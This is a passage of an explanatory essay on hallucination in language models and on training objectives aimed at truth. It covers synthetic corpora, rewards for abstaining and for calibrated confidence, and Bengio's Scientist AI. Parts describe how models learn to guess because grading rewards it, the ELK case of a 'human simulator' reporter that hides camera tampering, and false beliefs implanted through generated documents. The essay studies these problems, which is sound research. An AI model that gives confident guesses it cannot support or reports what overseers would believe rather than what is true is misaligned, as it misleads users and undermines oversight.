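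One plausible explanation is that these examples teach the model to state answers that its stored information doesn't support. Another is that the new facts overwrite old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) examined the second possibility using invented biographies. Fine-tuning a model on new people quickly damaged what it had stored about the people in its earlier training data.

A factually correct fine-tuning example can be harmless for one model but cause hallucination in another, depending partly on what the model has already learned. Fact-checking alone therefore can't show developers whether an example will cause hallucination.

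### A corpus written from Wikipedia

SYNTH, a corpus that the French company PleIAs released in November 2025, combines several of these remedies. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how the company and its academic partners produced almost 80 billion tokens, mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model wrote questions about a passage, and another used the passage to write reasoning and an answer. The team used each passage about 100 times, varying the type of question, the language and the supposed user. In 20% of cases, the question was misleading, absurd or ambiguous, and the answer was a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply.

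The text is therefore based on a source, but it may still contain errors, because the model that wrote the answers could misread a passage and Wikipedia contains mistakes. The corpus also includes arithmetic, creative writing and other exercises that don't state facts about the world.

To test the effect of the data, the researchers trained one model on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents. All three had the same design, 600 million parameters and the same number of training steps. The Wikipedia and PDF models couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers after pretraining, so the researchers also fine-tuned them briefly.

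| Training text | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 tests with open answers |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |

The model trained on SYNTH led by 16 to 17 percentage points on the multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on the others. Text generated from Wikipedia is unlikely to be more truthful than Wikipedia, so greater truthfulness probably doesn't explain the gain over the model trained on Wikipedia. Varied wording and practice at answering questions are more likely causes, as in the experiments with invented biographies. Some of the gap on the multiple-choice tests may come from the other two models' trouble with the format, since both scored close to chance on MMLU.

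The three models used similar amounts of compute for training, not counting the compute used to write the SYNTH corpus. Including its share of that compute, the SYNTH model took 2,379 GPU-hours, compared with about 945 for the Wikipedia model and 1,019 for the PDF model. That total excludes more than 81,000 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced the examples used to train the models that wrote the questions and answers. The corpus therefore reflects some of the abilities of a much stronger model as well as facts from Wikipedia.

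### How often the SYNTH models were right

The researchers asked several models about 500 subjects from the Wikipedia articles behind SYNTH. Another model split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the article. Precision is the share of supported claims among those the article either supported or contradicted. The macro score is the share of all claims in an answer that the article supported, averaged across answers, so claims the article neither supported nor contradicted also lower it.

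| Model | Training tokens | Precision | Macro score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 600 million parameters | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3, 600 million | About 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | About 5 trillion | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| SYNTH mixture of experts, 13 billion | 50 billion | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE mixture of experts, 7 billion | About 5.1 trillion | 82.6% | 33.4% |
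| DeepSeek mixture of experts, 16 billion | About 2 trillion | 82.9% | 38.3% |

*It's All Training* claims that the SYNTH models lead on both measures at every size. In its results, however, the SYNTH mixture of experts (a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token) led only on the macro score. The two competing models had slightly higher precision, by margins too small to be meaningful. All the SYNTH models also had an advantage because the test subjects came from their own source articles.

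These results are impressive for so little training text, but about one in five checkable claims was still false. The models had trained on many questions about the same articles, so missing articles can't explain most of the errors. The errors could come from weak retention, weak retrieval, or mistakes in the generated answers, and the results don't distinguish between these causes.

The researchers then asked about 600 subjects whose Wikipedia articles they had not used. The SYNTH mixture-of-experts model declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects from its source articles. When it answered, its precision was 62%. OLMoE, which had trained on far more of the web, declined 7% of the time and had a precision of 81%. Half of the new subjects had titles that never appeared in the SYNTH training text. On these, the SYNTH model declined 74% of the time and had a precision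 of 55% when it answered.

The SYNTH model abstained at a high rate even though nobody had labelled these subjects as unknown during training. The examples of refusals and cautious replies seem to have taught it to abstain on other unfamiliar subjects too. This greatly reduced the number of false claims but also removed most of the true ones. Across the 600 questions, the SYNTH model's attempted answers contained 960 supported claims and 596 contradicted ones, while OLMoE's contained 10,581 supported and 2,459 contradicted.

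The written reasoning in SYNTH also marks some claims as certain and others as uncertain. In the mixture of experts, answers had a lower average factual score when uncertain marks outnumbered certain ones (0.41 compared with 0.50). The smallest SYNTH model, with 56 million parameters, made slightly fewer claims when its reasoning contained more marks of uncertainty, but those claims were no less accurate than usual. When the researchers retrained the 600-million-parameter model without written reasoning, its TruthfulQA score fell from 42.6% to 33.5%, but its recall of facts hardly changed.

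## Does training after pretraining replace the text objective with a truthful one?

In post-training, developers can reward a model for something other than predicting text. They mainly reward it for imitating chosen answers, winning human approval, or passing an automatic check. None of these directly rewards truth, though checking a formal proof comes very close. Approval from someone who can't verify an answer may have little to do with whether it is true.

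### What each stage rewards

Post-training usually begins with imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. People or stronger models write answers to sample questions, and the model learns to predict those answers with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. A developer can make sure every answer is true, but the loss still depends only on the probability the model assigned to the words. If the writer knew when a minor painter was born and the model hasn't learned it, this stage trains the model to give a date anyway. Such examples may have caused the rise in hallucination that Gekhman and colleagues found.

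In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more probable. To reward human approval, developers have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict their choices, and use its predictions as the reward. This favours true answers where people can recognise them, which fits earlier findings, cited by Kalai and colleagues, that such training makes models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But few raters know a minor painter's birthday. If they prefer a definite date to "I don't know", the model gets a higher reward for inventing one.

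With automatic checks, a program compares the model's final answer with a known one, runs tests on its code, or verifies a formal proof. Each check can still let something false through:

- Two mistakes that cancel out can lead to the right final answer, and so can a lucky guess. The known answer may also be wrong, as some were in the physics test that GPT-6 Astra took.
- A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers.
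- A verified proof establishes only the formal statement given to the checker, which may differ from the claim in the accompanying text.

A proof checker needs no answer key, so it can also reward correct work on problems that nobody has solved.

### Why guessing pays

Checks on final answers typically give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing an unknown birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the correct answer.

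Many of the tests that developers use to compare models also favor guessing over admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests do not directly cause hallucinations, but developers who want high scores have a reason to train models that guess.

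Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. The instructions name a confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $c$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $c - t$, so answering beats declining exactly when $c > t$. The table shows the average score from answering at 60% and 90% confidence.

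| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% sure | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the model that is 60% sure should decline, because it would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. The model that is 90% sure should answer. The September 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, although its confidence is below the threshold.

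Kalai and colleagues want the threshold put in the instructions for the main tests, including programming tests, and not only in special tests of hallucination. If the instructions don't give the penalty for wrong answers, a model that often declines to answer does best when the penalty is severe, and one that rarely declines does best when it is mild, so no imperfect model is best in general. If the threshold is stated, one model can adapt to each case. An auditor can then raise the threshold and check whether the model declines more often.

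### What reinforcement learning did to GPT-4

A model can respond sensibly to such a penalty only if it has a usable estimate of its chance of being right. Post-training can damage the estimate that pretraining provides. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's 2023 calibration charts for GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right. After reinforcement learning, they matched much less well.

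A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose option A is right 60% of the time on some group of questions and option B is right 40% of the time. A model that picks A with probability $q$ earns an average of

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

points under right-or-wrong grading. This is highest at $q = 1$, whereas the cross-entropy loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model towards always choosing A. Its accuracy rises from 52% to 60%, but its probabilities no longer contain the information that A is wrong 40% of the time. GPT-4's training relied on human preferences as well as correct answers, but any reward that is higher on average for A pushes the probabilities in the same direction.

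A calibrated base model has to make some errors about arbitrary facts, and it can avoid them only by becoming less calibrated. In a 2025 talk, Vempala pointed out that GPT-4's post-training reduced both hallucination and calibration. Losing calibration is useful when training moves probability from guesses to "I don't know", but harmful when the model puts more probability on its guesses.

### Rewarding a model for declining

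*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the penalty formula. It compared this with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else.

The training method compares several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Suppose the model tries a question twice, inventing an answer once and declining once. Under the two-value reward, both attempts score −1, so neither becomes more probable. Under the three-value reward, the invented answer scores −1 and declining scores 0, so the average is −0.5 and declining becomes more probable. When the other attempts are mostly correct, the average is above 0 and declining becomes less probable.

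The experiments also covered imitation and a version of training on human feedback. In one form of imitation, Wei and colleagues first sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was correct, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know".

The table shows averages over four sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. In the remaining cases, the model declined to answer.

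| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Imitation of correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| Imitation, with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Human feedback | 20.7% | 57.8% | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| Two-value reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
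| Three-value reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Training the model to imitate correct answers taught it to answer every question. Without documents, this training made it wrong three times out of four and reduced its accuracy. With the two-value reward, the model gave the most correct answers but almost never declined to answer. The three-value reward cut wrong answers by more than half compared with the untrained model. On CRAG, one of the four sets, Wei and colleagues report that wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% with documents, while correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

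With documents, this caution left accuracy about eight percentage points lower under the three-value reward than under the two-value reward. Without documents, about 40% of the answers the model still gave were wrong. A penalty of 1 allows many such errors because it makes answering worthwhile at any confidence above 50%. A developer of a medical assistant would probably want a higher penalty.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

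Declining hides whatever the model does know, and a fixed threshold suits some users better than others. Another possibility is to have the model give its best answer along with a number for its confidence, and to reward both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence that the model states. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts. Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The average reward is highest when the model states $q = p$, and it then equals

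$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

The model therefore scores highest on average when it chooses the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that the answer is right. If that probability is 60%, the model scores 0.36 on average when it states 60%, but only 0.20 when it states 100%.

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining would sometimes reward a model more for an answer that is certainly wrong than for one that might be right. A model with a 50% chance of being right would receive $0.5 - 0.693 = -0.193$ on average, even if it stated its confidence accurately. It could receive 0 by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded penalty can prevent this, so that the model doesn't give up correct answers to state its confidence accurately.

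They trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of cases, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed, so some uncertainty was justified. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
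|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the trained task, calibration became nearly perfect with almost no loss of accuracy. On other tests, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than in the base model, while the combined reward roughly halved the calibration error. That still left an average gap of 21 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy, too large for a user to rely on the stated numbers on unfamiliar subjects.

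The base model's poor result doesn't contradict the findings of Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured confidence by how often the same answer recurred in 50 attempts. Here the model had to state its confidence in words, and pretraining does little to reward accuracy in such statements.

### Pushing down popular falsehoods

A reward for caution reduces wrong answers but doesn't necessarily teach the model the right ones. *PretrainRL* tries to change the answers before post-training begins. It had base models answer questions, collected the wrong answers to which they assigned the highest probability, and paired them with the correct ones. Training then raised the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong ones, while keeping the ordinary loss for predicting the correct text.

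On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B from 16.3% to 48.6%. Continued pretraining on the same facts reached 38.5%. Without the text-prediction loss, accuracy fell to 13.1%, probably because training can satisfy the comparison by lowering the wrong answer's probability without making the right answer likely. In one example, the correct answer ranked 29th among the model's candidate answers, with a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-33}$.

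Training and testing used the same questions, so these scores show that the method helps a model memorise facts, but not that it makes the model more truthful about facts outside the training set. The method also does not reward abstaining. It lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 71.8% to 66.1%, but raised its score on one mathematics test.

### How often current models are wrong

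Figures for current models are easy to misread because "hallucination rate" has more than one meaning. Wei and colleagues use it for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, uses it for wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals.

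A model that answers 90 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines 5 has a hallucination rate of 50% by this second definition. A model that gets 10 right, gets 9 wrong and declines 81 has a rate of 10%, although nearly half the answers it gives are wrong. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, therefore also reports accuracy and a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

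The table shows these measures for three versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the published figures. The last column recalculates the score with a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.75.

| Model | Right | Wrong, out of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 43 | −1 |
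| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | 43 | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | About 12% | Over 50% | 67 | About 43 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Fable 5.1 answered more of the questions it was unsure of, so its extra right and wrong answers cancelled out. With a penalty of 3, it would have scored slightly below its predecessor, though both models might have declined to answer more often if they had been told about that penalty. Fable 5.2 was scored on the newer version of the test, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its improvement isn't due to easier questions.

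Other companies' models behave quite differently. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have a hallucination rate of 4%, so they answer at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. Even LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was no lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so its share of wrong answers must have been more than 40% lower.

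When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Models have improved quickly since then. The test is deliberately difficult, so models probably make errors much more often on it than in everyday conversations. The differences between companies' models also suggest that a model's tendency to guess depends partly on how its developer trained it, not just on its knowledge.

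Search provides facts that a model hasn't memorised, but Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search doesn't settle the question. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the untrained Llama model gave more right answers when it had documents, but its wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because it declined less often. For Qwen2.5 7B, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%. Combining documents with a reward for declining worked best for both models, with wrong answers at 18.8% for Llama and 14.6% for Qwen. These are small, older models, and current ones probably use search results better.

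### Where a checker exists

Models can now produce true mathematical statements that nobody had proved before. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or advanced about 9% of them.

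About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Lean is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. It catches slips such as sign errors, as long as the formal proof includes the step where they occur.

A proof checker can reward only valid proofs during training, and it can filter the model's output afterwards. If only one attempt in a hundred is valid, a mathematician can let the checker discard the other 99 and keep a result that is certainly proved, without having to trust the model. The number of solved problems alone doesn't show how much of the success came from rewards in training and how much from filtering, more computing power or better pretraining.

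Most questions have no such checker. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that rewards are reliable and easy to produce for proofs and programs, but for most other writing they are hard to produce and may not be reliable.

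Suppose a model writes a biography containing 30 claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being true. The chance that all 30 are true is only about 40%. If one false claim makes the whole text count as wrong, the model can improve its score by writing almost nothing. Scoring each claim separately avoids this, because the model can keep the claims it is sure of and leave out the others. But someone then has to check 30 claims against reliable sources, and some claims may have no source. If raters or another model do the checking, training rewards whatever they accept as true. Even a perfect check of every claim would miss a biography that misleads by leaving out an important fact.

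## What would a training objective aimed at truth look like?

Rewards for correct answers work only where a person or program can tell which answers are correct. On most subjects, a model's main evidence is what people have written. An objective aimed at truth would have to train the model to use that text as evidence instead of only predicting it. The model would need to give separate probabilities to "x is true" and "someone wrote x", and training would need to score the first.

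### One claim, two probabilities

Take the medieval king again. A thousand popular books say he died of a fever, all following one chronicler, and one court record says a courtier poisoned him. Suppose that the record is strong evidence but not proof, and that a historian starts with these invented figures:

- Before any evidence, poison has a probability of 10%.
- The chronicler would certainly write "fever" if the king died of one, and would also write it in 80% of poisonings, because the court would hide the crime.
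- Such a record would exist in 30% of poisonings and, as a forgery, in 0.3% of deaths from fever.

The odds of poison against fever are then

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.8}{1}\times\frac{0.3}{0.003}\approx 8.9,$$

so the probability that the king was poisoned is about 90%. The probability that the next popular book says "fever" is still over 99%. Both figures are right, and cross-entropy loss on the books scores only the second.

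The thousand books count as one piece of evidence because they copy one source. If they were independent, each would multiply the odds against fever by 0.8, and eleven would make fever the more likely cause. The probability that a claim is true therefore depends on how people came to make it, which a count of the claims doesn't show.

### Why truth is hard to score

If the true cause of the king's death were known, training could apply the usual loss to the historian's 90% estimate that he was poisoned. The loss would be 0.105 nats if he was poisoned and 2.303 nats if he wasn't. But the corpus contains only the books and the record. Developers could pay people to label claims as true or false, but those labels would also be people's claims, which can be wrong.

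*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a model predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. To predict that picture, the model must in some way represent the tampering. The developers want the model to report the tampering, so they train an extra output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for people to label.

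Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" reads the answer from the model's own representation of events. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would answer. They give the same answers in every case that people label correctly, so they have the same loss. They differ when the tampering fools the viewer, which is when the developers most need the truth.

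Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people mislabel 2% of the training cases, a direct translator that can't predict those mistakes has a loss of at least 0.098 nats per question, while a human simulator that predicts them can get close to zero.

One suggested remedy was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or respond more to changes in the model's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without reporting what the state represents.

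These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training, and the success of some truth probes suggests that the relevant information is often present in the model and can be read. But the loss alone gives no reason to expect training to produce the translator.

### Scientist AI

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build a system called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the system mainly as a way to build capable AI that has no goals of its own, and separately argues that it would be accurate.

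The first step, called contextualization, is to relabel the training data. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are still stated as facts. Everything else becomes a record that someone said it, with the source, place and date.

| Original text | Training record | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A Flat Earth website says the Earth accelerates upward | The website stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward | Claim |
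| "Red is the best color" | A named person said that red is the best color | Claim |
| A program multiplies 17 by 23 and prints 391 | 17 × 23 = 391 | Fact |

Relabelling each statement as a claim made by its source turns a corpus full of falsehoods into error-free data, because the source did make the claim. But relabelling alone would only teach a model who says what.

The second step is to treat truth as a hidden variable, something the model never observes but uses to explain what it observes. Whenever the data includes a record of someone claiming x, training must include "x is true" among the possible explanations. One part of the system, the Explainer, proposes explanations, and another, the Predictor, gives each one a probability.

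A simplified case with a single hidden variable shows how this can train a probability of truth. Let $q$ be the Predictor's probability that x is true. Let $a$ be the probability that a source would write x if it were true, and $b$ the probability that it would write x if it were false. The record then has the probability

$$r = aq + b(1-q),$$

and its loss, $-\log r$, changes with $q$ at the rate

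$$-\frac{a-b}{aq+b(1-q)}.$$

For a careful source with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, raising $q$ lowers the loss, so each such record makes the model more confident that x is true. For a source that writes x equally often whether or not it is true, $a = b$ and the rate is zero, so the record has no effect on $q$, however often the source repeats itself. Each record includes details about its source so that the model can learn such differences.

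The third step sets the target for all these probabilities. The system starts with a prior, a set of initial probabilities for different causal models of the world, which might favour models with short descriptions. It then updates them on the records. If $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ the set of $n$ records, the target for a statement $y$ in context $c$ is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y \mid c) = P_0(y \mid c, D_n).$$

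Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero only when the Predictor's probabilities equal these.

The Predictor outputs a probability for a statement rather than a sampled sentence. If a painter's birthday is missing from the data, the Predictor can give each date a probability of 1/365, which accurately reflects the missing information. A calibrated text generator would usually have to write one of the dates. The Predictor could still predict text, since a user could use the claim form to ask what the next book will say about the king and the factual form to ask how he died.

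### What if almost all the data are claims?

Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly every record would be in the claim form, so the model might never learn what the factual form means in subjects such as history or politics. Bengio and colleagues reply that the hidden variable gives the factual form some training in every domain where people make claims. In mathematics and the sciences, measurements and proofs also train it directly.

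This reply explains how "x is true" receives a training signal, but not why the variable would come to mean truth. The formula for $r$ gives the same value if we replace $q$ with $1-q$ and swap $a$ with $b$, so a model whose variable means "x is false" would predict the records equally well. The variable could also come to mean "educated people believe x", in which case the Predictor would resemble the human simulator.

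Bengio and colleagues argue that a variable's meaning has to fit a lot of evidence at once. The same words appear in claims, measurements and proofs, and their meaning must stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. A variable with some other meaning would fit this evidence less well or need a longer description. They add that states of the world generally cause people's beliefs, so a single fact about a chemical compound can explain what many unconnected people say about it. A model that treated each opinion as basic would need a separate explanation for each.

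This is persuasive where measurements often contradict popular opinion, because a variable that means "people believe x" would fit those measurements badly. It is weaker where almost all the evidence is opinion. Krestnikov's small models did not favour correct mathematics over an equally common and consistent false system. Those models had no hidden truth variables and no records marked as fact, so they don't test the proposal directly, but they do suggest that favouring compact explanations isn't enough.

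Bengio and colleagues describe the dominance of factual explanations as an assumption that developers should test in any system they build. One test would give the model the same statement in factual form and in claim form, then compare its answers. Another would use subjects on which the training data contained almost only claims.

They also offer a partial answer to the diamond problem. The Explainer has to give its reasons in ordinary language, and the Predictor's probabilities for those reasons feed into the final answer. A plausible-looking reason that doesn't support the conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, which the objective penalises. They acknowledge that the network could still hold information that never appears in a statement.

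Another objection is that some claims, such as moral ones, may be neither true nor false. The system can record that someone said torture is wrong without settling whether moral claims can be true or false. The argument for accuracy then applies only to statements that are true or false.

### Consistent probabilities can still be wrong

The Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over hidden explanations, and a well-trained one should give the same answer both ways. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to a news source being careful. It gives the source's report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless. Its direct answer should then be $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 75\%$.

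Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models for this kind of consistency, although none had been trained for it as Scientist AI would be. Each model saw a short set of records, such as a source's past reports, and gave each probability in a separate conversation. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own averages by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

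Inconsistency was a useful warning sign, since in every model the answers with large inconsistencies were further from the correct probability, by a factor of 2.2 to 4.8 on average. But consistency didn't guarantee accuracy. On a log-odds scale, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from its own averages by 0.08 and from the correct probabilities by 0.34. Some questions described the evidence only with words such as "usually", so even a perfectly consistent model could get the numbers wrong. A model could also give perfectly consistent probabilities for what people would say rather than for what is true.

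### What the proposal leaves open

Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabelling must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Someone would have to decide which statements count as facts, which is difficult. For example, they count the statement that the Earth orbits the Sun as a verified fact, but it is a conclusion from many measurements rather than a single reading. If a false statement entered the data in factual form, the system would treat it as an observation.

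Their guarantees also describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. For example, they count it as a failure if the Predictor gives more than 95% probability to something that the posterior gives less than 90%. They prove that such failures become rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people ask. Much of the practical difficulty is in meeting that assumption, because computing the posterior exactly is generally infeasible. They suggest wide safety margins and declining to answer when the approximation is poor.

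Even an exact posterior can be wrong, because the prior may be bad or the data may be insufficient. If the court record had never existed, its absence would count slightly against poison, and the historian's figures would give poison a probability of about 6%. That would be the right conclusion from the evidence whether or not the courtier did it. Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest because it depends only on the prior and the evidence, and they accept that it may be mistaken.

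The design has not yet been tested in practice. According to Be Giant's book excerpt *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Do models learn to trust reliable sources?

Simpler experiments keep the ordinary text-prediction loss and mark where each text came from. In an early example, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people whose names had been replaced with random strings. Separate "definitions" matched strings to people, and each began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and those with the second never did.

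The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, without including any questions about them. All of these definitions were correct, but the model answered questions about the new strings better when the definition had the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds equally well, so the difference was in how much it used their content elsewhere. The effect was small but statistically significant, and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters.

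The model may have learned partly to discount the unreliable source, not just to rely on the reliable tag. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did even better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this result, and it didn't hold when they combined the two stages of training.

The first tag was also "reliable" only in the narrow sense that it agreed with other text in the training data, which is what made it useful. If the questions had repeated a popular error, the same process would presumably have favoured the tag that agreed with it.

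Larger experiments have used real web addresses. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's source website address before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters reached an average score of 56.7% on ten tests after 160 billion tokens. A model trained without the addresses scored 55.7% after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%. On TruthfulQA, adding the addresses raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, though each figure comes from a single training run.

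The address in the prompt also affected accuracy. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. This shows that the model linked addresses to different kinds of text, but the user still had to choose the better source. Gao and colleagues concluded from tests with scrambled addresses that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

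Labeling training text with its URL may help a model more than labeling it with a quality score. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with URLs on 60 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 100 billion, while scores for educational quality made no noticeable difference. Labels can also do harm. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt.

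Without such labels, models readily learn false claims from plausible documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents for each false claim, in forms such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with ordinary web text. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The model often used such claims in related tasks and defended them when challenged. It held less firmly to claims that contradict basic science, such as a false law of gravity, which suggests that models partly resist claims that conflict with their other knowledge.

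Experiments that name sources in the prompt have had mixed results. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information and found that they ranked types of source by credibility in much the same order. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse their preference, as if the copies were independent evidence. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers after reading a claim. The size of the change barely correlated with the source's reliability (0.03) or its popularity (0.07). When the prompt told the models to rate each source first, the correlation with their own ratings was still only 0.46, so their answers often didn't reflect those ratings.
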